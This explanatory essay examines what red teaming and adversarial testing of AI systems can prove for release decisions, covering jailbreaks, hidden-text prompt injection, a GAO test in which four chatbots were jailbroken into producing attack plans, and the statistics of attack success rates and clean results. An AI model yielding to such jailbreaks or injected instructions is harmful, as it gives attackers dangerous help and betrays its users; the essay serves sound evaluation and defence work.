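# What adversarial testing can and cannot establish for AI deployment decisions

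## What is adversarial testing, and which deployment decisions is it asked to support?

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. Testers send inputs that an ordinary user would never send, or plant misleading material where the system will read it, and record what happens. When people or programs play the attacker, this is usually called red teaming. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Developers test their models this way before release and publish a summary in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, safeguards and known weaknesses and is often most of the information available to buyers and regulators.

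A harmless example comes from DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. In August 2023, the organisers of a contest there hid a credit card number in language models and invited visitors to extract it by chatting with the models. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, reports that the challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which more than a thousand succeeded.

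### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its replies, monitoring its users or banning accounts. For example, if a school runs a homework helper, a chatbot that may explain a method but must not give the final answer, a filter that deletes final answers from its replies is a safeguard. Developers tend to combine several safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth, with layers in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Testers do not always attack all the layers together, and the filter may still block an attack that succeeds against the model alone.

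A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a pupil might attempt one by asking the helper to write a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer sheet.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the system reads. Suppose a teacher asks the helper to summarise a web page about volcanoes, and the page contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to end every summary with a limerick about turnips. If the limerick appears, the injection worked. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, that this can happen because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. They call this kind of attack "indirect" prompt injection, and also use "prompt injection" for some attacks that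 users type in themselves. In an indirect attack, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

A threat model states who the attackers are, what skill, access and resources they have, and what harm they seek. For the homework helper, the attacker might be a fourteen-year-old with a free account and one free evening, who wants the answers to tomorrow's worksheet. A filter that stops this pupil may not stop a firm that sells answer keys and can put two programmers on the job for a month. A test result showing that nobody got through therefore means little without knowing who tried. For high-risk uses, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the attacker is an insider, which tools the attacker can reach, how much social engineering the rules allow, and what counts as success.

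### Where the practice comes from, and the forms it takes

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security, and it was widely used within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A security red team attacks a particular network and succeeds when it gains access it should not have, but there is no such agreement on what it means to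 "break" a language model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also criticises AI companies for mostly attacking finished models, whereas military red teams existed to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it.

The term "adversarial testing" now covers several different activities. In expert red teaming, chosen specialists in fields such as biology, law or computer security attack a system manually. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six publicly reported exercises and found that expert teams worked with few limits on time or computing power and sometimes received versions of a model without its guardrails. Experts test a system in depth, but the choice of experts largely determines which risks they examine.

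In automated red teaming, a program, often another language model, writes hostile prompts in bulk, and a second program judges the replies. This gives broad coverage, but the results depend on the judging program. In the automated exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the judging programs were trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue, which covered only certain kinds of offence. A fixed benchmark of hostile prompts, such as HarmBench, is more standardised. Every model gets the same prompts, so a developer can check whether a new version fails on prompts that the old one resisted. However, the prompts do not adapt to the model being tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that the line between automated red teaming and benchmarking has become blurry.

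Public competitions bring in many and varied testers. The DEF CON contest drew more than 2,200 people, who had 50-minute slots to attack eight models on 21 set challenges. Because the organisers fixed the challenges in advance, participants could not score by finding a kind of failure the organisers had not thought of, and some doubted that the event counted as red teaming. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under time limits kept returning to whichever risk was easiest to trigger and could leave harder ones untested. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw, has no such time limit, but it pays only for successes, so it usually leaves no record of how many attempts failed.

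### Three jobs under one name

Testers can find faults just as well without that record, but they cannot measure how often faults occur. Assuring that a system is safe enough for a given use is a third, separate task.

A tester who uses the play trick to get the homework helper to answer one worksheet has found a fault, and the transcript is enough evidence for the school to start fixing it. To learn how common such failures are, the school would need a defined set of attempts, a rule for judging each reply, and some reason to think that the attempts resemble what pupils will do. The result would be an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful under stated conditions. Whether the helper is good enough for next term also depends on how much harm a leaked answer would do, whether teachers would notice, and failures that no tester has thought of.

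People easily confuse these three jobs because one exercise can yield material for all of them. Judges at DEF CON accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real vulnerability. That figure is a share of what contestants handed in, on challenges picked by the organisers, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary conversation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines more generally when attack success rates count as measurements of a system's safety. The paper also quotes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. On that view, the red team identifies what is worth measuring and leaves the measurement to someone else.

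*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that adversarial testing exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears. So they also don't measure whether a user could use the content, or how much it adds to what the same user could find in a library.

### The decisions that cite the results

A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, delay, keep running or withdraw a system, including when the system is used inside the company that built it. The people who make these choices cite the same kinds of test results but need to know different things.

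| Decision | What the people deciding need to know |
|---|---|
| General release | Whether the safeguards hold against anyone who can open an account, including patient and skilled attackers, and how bad the worst reachable outcome is |
| Restricted release | How much the risk falls when only selected users have access, and whether the restriction itself can be bypassed |
| Delay | Whether a known fault is serious enough to wait for, and whether waiting will bring a repair or a better test |
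| Internal use | What the system could do with the permissions that staff give it, even with no outside attacker |
| Purchase | Whether the vendor's results carry over to the buyer's own data, tools and users |
| Certification | Whether failures under an agreed procedure stay below a limit set beforehand, and for exactly which version |
| Withdrawal | Whether a fault seen in service is real and within users' reach, and whether a repair would do instead |

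Some deployment decisions require much less evidence from testing than others. A single reproduced failure can justify a delay if it is bad enough. General release and certification require evidence about failures that testing did not find.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers treated this possibility, which nobody had demonstrated, as reason enough to add safeguards but not to withhold the models. Certification requires a stricter standard. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of the rules under which groups of AI agents operate, proposes certifying a rule only if the rates of collapse and exploitation in testing stay below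 stated limits, and repeating the certification after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rule. It states explicitly that its benchmark numbers do not transfer to other deployments, so each operator has to rerun the procedure.

### Presence and absence

The problem of failures that testing does not find is older than AI. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...". He argued that even a simple program can receive so many different inputs that a fast machine would take millions of years to try them all. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones.

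People who quote Dijkstra's line usually leave out his next point, that testing is the only thing one can do as long as one treats a program as a black box. He proposed studying the program's structure and using it to show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. This mostly isn't possible yet for a large language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read well enough to argue from a few cases to all the rest.

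The dictum has limits even for ordinary software, and the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some. If a function accepts only a handful of inputs, a programmer can test them all. A programmer can also sort inputs into classes, prove that all members of a class behave alike, and test one from each. The essay adds that a little testing may find a real bug, while a little formal proof achieves almost nothing. A proof also establishes only that a program conforms to its specification, which may itself be wrong. Language models rarely have a full specification to begin with, since no document lists every reply that would be harmful.

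The following sections cover how far the dictum holds for AI. There is already a dispute about the word "never". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a clean result, meaning a test that found no failure, can be strong evidence against harms above a calculable frequency, but that no passive benchmark of feasible size can provide such evidence against rarer harms.

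### Trust, theatre or snapshot

Opinions on how much the results should count fall roughly into three camps. The first treats adversarial testing as a foundation for trust and compliance. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls automated red teaming "no longer optional" and argues for integrating it into corporate governance and regulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more measured. It describes red teaming as a recognised pillar of risk assessment and one of the techniques that can supply evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In this camp's favour, adversarial testing does find vulnerabilities, and a regulator who is not allowed to ask for test results has to rely on promises.

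Feffer and colleagues named the opposing worry when they asked whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater", where theatre means a display that reassures without protecting. They were criticising a 2023 US executive order that mentioned red teaming eight times but didn't specify which risks it should catch, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. In the six exercises they examined, goals were often vague, and only half of the public reports gave specific examples of the harmful behaviour found. They accepted that companies may use red teaming well in private, and they drew up a list of questions to ask before, during and after any exercise. Their evidence was limited to what companies chose to disclose about models from 2023 or earlier. In 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage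 the risks of more capable models, so the criticism that red teaming has no stated purpose is now weaker. But *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that red teams still favour risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulatory compliance or that have caused a public controversy.

The third camp accepts red-teaming results but interprets them more narrowly. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, drew on a workshop of researchers, officials and company staff to argue that the results are a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and no assurance of safety. CSET says people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Its main argument holds even though it somewhat blurs the three jobs, describing red teaming as an attempt to measure security while also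 saying that current practice yields no quantifiable results about risk. Vassilev and colleagues likewise warn that a test captures vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find, so they recommend continuing to test after release.

The first and third camps disagree less than they seem to. Those who want test results in a compliance file and those who call them a snapshot can agree on every fact about an exercise and still disagree about whether its conditions were close enough to real use. Developers can help resolve this by publishing the threat model, the version tested, the safeguards in place, and how many attempts failed and how many succeeded. Without these details, buyers cannot check whether a vendor's result applies to their own systems.

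## What does a successful attack prove?

A successful, repeatable attack proves that this version of the system, in this configuration, can fail in this way. If the homework helper gives away an answer inside a play, one transcript refutes the claim that it never gives away answers, even if it refused a thousand times before. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes red teaming used for this purpose as a type of "existence proof".

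Repeating an attack matters because language models generate text partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail on the next try. If a second person gets the same result, the developer can rule out a faulty record or an unusual setting, and can rerun the attack after fixing the problem.

After a successful attack, the school still doesn't know the failure rate, which needs a separate measurement, or how many evenings a pupil would have to spend on it. The leaked answer might also be wrong, and a pupil who could copy the worksheet from a friend in two minutes gains little from a jailbreak.

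### The GAO tests

In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, describes how its investigators got four chatbots to help plan violent attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the report. The investigators chose the most-used platforms as of April 2026, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, they ran one test on each platform, with two assigned at random to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. The developers didn't know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

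Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing requests or removing information. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't say which platform produced which result, because it worried that others might copy the tests.

This shows that the versions tested could give such help with their safeguards on. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies that operate them. That is true if control means that a company can enforce its rules on every user. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings but didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system.

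Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and all four companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since. Google's reply is fair, but it only limits the finding to the versions GAO tested. It isn't evidence that newer versions resist attack, which would have to be established by testing them.

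IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses under review on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and generally got more refusals and safer alternatives. This is some evidence of improvement, although OpenAI ran the check itself and GAO's report doesn't independently verify it. A replay also can't adapt to the new model's replies. If the model refuses the twelfth message, the recorded thirteenth may no longer make sense, whereas a live investigator would try something else. The replay suggests that the original requests are less likely to work on the new model, but it is weaker evidence of what an investigator could get from that model in another 12 hours.

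Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO shared findings with the companies on request. Everyone else has to trust its account of the conversations, because publishing them in full would give readers a guide to bypassing the safeguards.

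### How often, and with how much effort?

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests describe a single moment, are too few to be statistically significant, and should not be used to rank the platforms. One success in one try is very little evidence of how often attacks succeed on that platform.

The four tests together are a little more informative than that concession suggests, because they indicate that this team, working in this way on the spring versions, could probably expect to succeed more often than not. If a day's work of this kind had a one-in-ten chance of success on each platform, and the outcomes were independent, all four attempts would succeed about once in 10,000 repetitions of the exercise. Even with a one-in-two chance on each platform, all four would succeed only once in sixteen.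 The results don't show how other people would do, or what share of all dangerous requests the chatbots answer.

A test earlier in 2026 with a different design did count responses. GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes how researchers from CNN and the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses. That figure measures how often chatbots help one sort of user with one set of requests. GAO's tests can't measure how often chatbots help, but its checks with experts give a better idea of whether the help was any good.

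The effort involved is also only partly clear. GAO's investigators needed at most twelve hours, but GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, so the investigators were persistent. This matters for a deployment decision because a safeguard that takes most of a day to defeat may stop someone acting on impulse but will do little to hinder a group that has been planning for months.

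An attacker also risks getting caught. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. In a real case, a late suspension might still alert someone before an attack took place. The tests did not measure how likely that is.

### Was the output correct, and did it add anything?

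A jailbroken model can confidently give false information, so GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that a device built to the instructions would detonate. Walsh told Cybernews, in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", while the grid plans had some minor problems. That description of the bomb plans seems too generous. One platform proposed an attack date that did not match any scheduled event, and according to GAO's results, only the two bomb platforms proposed exact dates. On their site visits, the investigators also found that one map showed roads in the wrong place and another plan ignored high walls.

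GAO called the plans "largely viable". It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and said the success of an actual attack would also depend on other circumstances. For safety, the investigators modified some checks, and they didn't test every instruction.

It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from. GAO pointed to its methodology and answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both may be right, but the source of the details matters because an experienced investigator can fill a gap in a plan without noticing it, while a novice may get stuck there. Much of the worry about chatbots concerns novices.

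A grading method from Scale, a company that sells red teaming, could help separate these contributions. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) ask what the user would still have to supply after reading the model's reply. Someone given an explanation of an attack program still has to write the program and find a target, while someone given working code only has to find a target. They grade the conversation as a whole because attackers may split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

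Even a correct and complete answer may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. GAO states that the information "wasn't new", but claims that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring the speed advantage was outside its scope. GAO therefore measured the time taken with a chatbot, but the weeks or months without one are an estimate.

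GAO's tests had no comparison group. A controlled comparison would give the same planning task to two groups of similar people, one with a chatbot and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. Experts would grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. The difference between the groups' grades would measure the added harm, which researchers often call uplift.

There is a plausible argument for taking GAO's result seriously even though the information wasn't new. Collecting scattered facts, discarding the wrong ones and fitting the rest together takes time and some skill, and a plot that takes a day to prepare gives other people less chance to notice it than one that takes two months. GAO didn't test this argument. But a plan is only part of an attack, and as Walsh told Cybernews, the AI can't go down to the store for you. Homeland Security Newswire argues that how much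 a chatbot's weak safeguards matter depends on the other defences behind them, most of which it considers unfinished.

An attacker could also use a different AI model. Oathout and colleagues point out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer many requests that the leading closed models refuse. They argue that a closed model protects no one by refusing to tell a developer how a port scanner works, since an attacker will turn to a more permissive model. (A port scanner finds where a network accepts connections, and defenders use it as much as intruders do.) The argument is convincing for such basic and widely useful knowledge, but weaker for rarer and more dangerous help, because every supplier could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

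GAO's finding is therefore good evidence that the safeguards in place in the spring had a serious gap, and enough reason to retest the current versions and look for the cause. It does not show that people with chatbots carry out more attacks than people without them. A regulator who wanted to withdraw a chatbot for that reason would need a comparison of the two groups, or evidence from real cases.

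### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually report how often a system fails as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains this number by analogy with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of the trial patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% of those on the old one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know the survival rates among all the patients who might take the drugs, which the trial can only estimate.

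An attack success rate is likewise an estimate. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, which has no definite value until the testers specify what counts as success, the population of harmful goals they sample from, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. For the homework helper, a success might be a correct final answer, the goals might be all the questions on next term's worksheets, and the conditions might be one free account and ten messages.

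According to the paper, two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. A doctor would not, for example, compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. GAO's platforms fail this condition because a platform that helped with a bomb was doing a different task from one that helped with a grid attack. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each reported rate to measure its underlying quantity accurately.

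Giving two systems the same tasks does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the test set-up may suit one of them better. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic admitted its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks involving external tools.

A common mistake is to compare attack success rates that are based on different numbers of tries. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer could therefore truthfully report a success rate of 1% and a critic 63% for the same model and attack. In general, if tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success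 in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

One published study, by Huang and colleagues, reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival method against Llama 2, a model from Meta. But the new method had 392 attempts at each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival had a single attempt. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of success. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show which method is better. In studies like this one, the success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack works at least once, not the share of all attempts that work, so anyone can raise it by allowing more attempts per request.

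*Comparison requires valid measurement* then tested how often repetition alone succeeds. It took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and gave each one, unaltered, to a small version of Llama 2 fifty times, with the model set to give unusually varied replies. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best specialised attack in the original study. The comparison is rough because the two studies did not score replies in exactly the same way, but some apparently sophisticated attacks may owe much of their success to the number of tries.

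An average success rate may also not show how risk is distributed across requests. A 1% rate could mean that each of 100 harmful requests has a 1% chance of being answered, or that the model always answers one of them and never answers the other 99. With 100 tries per request, an attacker would get answers to about 63 requests in the first case but only one in the second, where further tries wouldn't help. In another of the paper's experiments, the average single-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries varied considerably. When the model's replies became more random, many requests that had practically no chance of success gained a small one. In real use, the tries may also not be independent, for example if the company suspends the account after the twentieth refusal.

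### Errors in the prompts and the judge

A comparison with equal numbers of tries can still be invalid if some of the supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. In the same set of 160 requests, one of the "adult content" prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Helpful answers to harmless prompts are then counted as successful attacks, which raises the model's attack success rate.

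The judge, which may be a person or a program, makes mistakes as well. It misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. If *α* is the true success probability, the reported rate will on average be

hit rate × *α* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *α*),

where the hit rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. The paper gives an example of two systems that are equally unsafe, with a true success probability of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Per 100 replies, its figures work out as follows.

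| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80 | 80 |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge flags its replies more readily. In practice, one research team noticed that its judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Developers comparing systems should therefore check the judge against careful human verdicts for each system separately, since a single accuracy figure for the judge would not have revealed the problem in the table.

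### Scale's comparison of models

In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, and it published the results on 24 November. People wrote the prompts as single messages, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation when a reply was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues report violations on 44% of the prompts for the worst model, which was open-weight. Every closed frontier model was under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

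Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it does this kind of testing for AI developers, companies and public bodies, and a large gap between models makes the testing look necessary. Its customers include frontier labs, and closed models from such labs did well. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a good reason to want an independent rerun.

The comparison is reasonably sound for judging which models more often give usable offensive help in reply to a single message from this set, because all six received the same prompts and were judged by the same criterion. It is much less sound for judging how safe the models are to deploy. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code, but this test used only single messages. The result also doesn't show what a persistent attacker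 could achieve. If a model complied on 0.5% of independent tries at some request, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The percentages also depend on the mix of prompts, which may not resemble what criminals send.

The accuracy of these results depends mostly on the judge. With so many prompts, chance could shift them by at most about two percentage points either way, if the prompts are a fair sample. For judge error alone to explain the 44%, the judge would have to flag almost half of the worst model's harmless replies while flagging fewer than one in a hundred from the best models. That is hard to believe, so the worst model probably did answer far more of these prompts than the best two.

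The results for the two best models are more sensitive to the judge's errors. A rate under 1% means at most 18 violations in 1,849 replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would add about nine false violations, and a judge that missed half of the harmful replies would halve the measured violation rate. A buyer choosing between those two models would need people to reread the flagged replies and a sample of the ones the judge didn't flag.

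## How much safety does a clean test result show?

A test result is clean when every attack fails. A clean result can't prove that the system never fails, but it does make high failure rates implausible. Which rates it makes implausible depends mostly on the number of attempts.

### The rule of three

Suppose the school tests its homework helper on 520 prompts, and the helper never gives away an answer. If it fails on each prompt independently with probability *p*, it passes all *n* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attacks.

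Statisticians conventionally rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in a medical journal in 1983. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, and calculates that with no failures, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

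The clean result doesn't rule out a failure rate just under 0.57%, which would mean about 17 leaked answers a day if pupils ask the helper 3,000 questions a day. A helper that fails once in 1,000 prompts on average would pass the 520-prompt test 59% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰).

The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular helper fails on fewer than 0.57% of prompts. That probability also depends on what the school had reason to believe before the test. If the previous three versions all leaked answers, the school should trust a clean result on the fourth less than if none had.

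The rule of three works wherever the failures lie, as long as testers draw their prompts at random from the questions pupils will ask. A pollster can likewise estimate a party's support from a random sample without knowing where its voters live. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, object that anyone who infers reliability from tests has to make assumptions about how errors are spread over untried inputs, which is too strong for tests sampled this way. But adversarial testers rarely sample at random, so their limit applies to prompts like the ones they wrote, and Kaur found that two popular benchmarks differ measurably from ordinary chatbot traffic.

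The limit also depends on how many failures the judge catches. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to a little over 1.1%, because a helper that fails twice as often would then be just as likely to get a clean result.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident the school should be after the test, which the rule of three doesn't measure. The ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptably safe.

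Suppose the school calls a helper unsafe if it fails on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable if it fails on one in 2,000. The unsafe helper passes all 520 prompts with probability 0.59 and the acceptable one with probability 0.77, so the likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, also about 0.77. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the school thought the two possibilities equally likely, the probability that its helper is the unsafe one falls from 50% to about 44%, a drop that barely justifies the effort of testing.

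If both failure rates were ten times as high, one in 100 for an unsafe helper and one in 200 for a safe one, the same clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, and the probability that the helper is unsafe would fall from 50% to about 7%. So 520 clean prompts are strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

Kaur's paper, a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research arm of the security company APIsec, turns this into a general formula. Let *p* be the unsafe failure rate and *r* the acceptable rate as a fraction of it (one half in the example). For small *p*, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is roughly *e* to the power −*np*(1 − *r*). To push it down to some target *τ*, testers therefore need about

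*n* ≈ ln(1/*τ*) / (*p*(1 − *r*))

clean prompts. Kaur derives the target from the costs of wrongly releasing and wrongly delaying a system. The table gives Kaur's results for a likelihood ratio of 1/10, with an acceptable system that fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe system | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed for a likelihood ratio of 1/10 |
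|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur looked at eight public test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% when the failure rate is one in 100, and none is large enough at one in 1,000. (Two of the eight, including the largest, don't actually test for harmful replies, so the comparison is only about size.)

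The formula also gives the rarest failure that a given number of prompts can address. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the failures are rarer than about one in 72,000. Developers can calculate in advance how many prompts they need for more common failures, but for rarer ones Kaur recommends looking for another kind of evidence instead of using larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has good figures for how often models give, for example, usable help with biological weapons.

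The mathematics is sound and, as Kaur says, elementary. The exact boundary is less firm, since a developer who can run a million independent prompts lowers it tenfold. The developer also needs only half as many prompts if the unsafe system is being compared with one that practically never fails. Neither change affects the main finding, that ruling out a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many clean prompts.

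Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of one in 100, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, however, both results favour the safer system. A system that fails once in 100 should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails once in 200 should fail two or three times, so a single failure is a relatively good score. By Kaur's formulas, a single failure counts against the system only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, and a clean result is the stronger evidence only when that rate is above about 0.13%. A clean result therefore outweighs an opposing failure only in the narrow range between those rates. These comparisons concern failure rates, and a single reproduced failure still proves that the system can fail.

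Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts, because chance affects both scores. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is under 23%, so doing no worse than the old model on such a test is very weak evidence that the new one is as safe.

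### Would the testers have found the fault?

Skilled testers can get much more evidence from each attempt than a fixed list of prompts gives. Kaur's formula covers them too, once *p* gives way to the chance that the whole attack procedure succeeds. If the procedure succeeds against an unsafe system with probability *q*₁ and against an acceptable one with probability *q*₀, a single clean attempt has a likelihood ratio of

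(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

The school might hire a team that would get an answer out of 90% of leaky helpers and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to get an answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. With a fixed list, the school would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000.

A different team also breaks 90% of leaky helpers, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones too, perhaps because it counts a hint as an answer. A clean result from this team has a likelihood ratio of only two thirds, and five in a row are weaker evidence of safety than one from the more discriminating team. Both teams could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate against unsafe systems, but that rate is not enough to judge a team by, because how informative a clean result is depends on how much more often the team breaks unsafe systems than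 acceptable ones. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration.

To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the fault. The school could use last year's helper, which reliably leaked answers inside plays, and mix it with the new version so that the testers don't know which they are attacking. If the team breaks the old version in nine tries out of ten, its failure to break the new one is evidence that the new one lacks the fault. If it breaks the old version only once in ten tries, the clean result may just mean that the team isn't very good at finding the fault.

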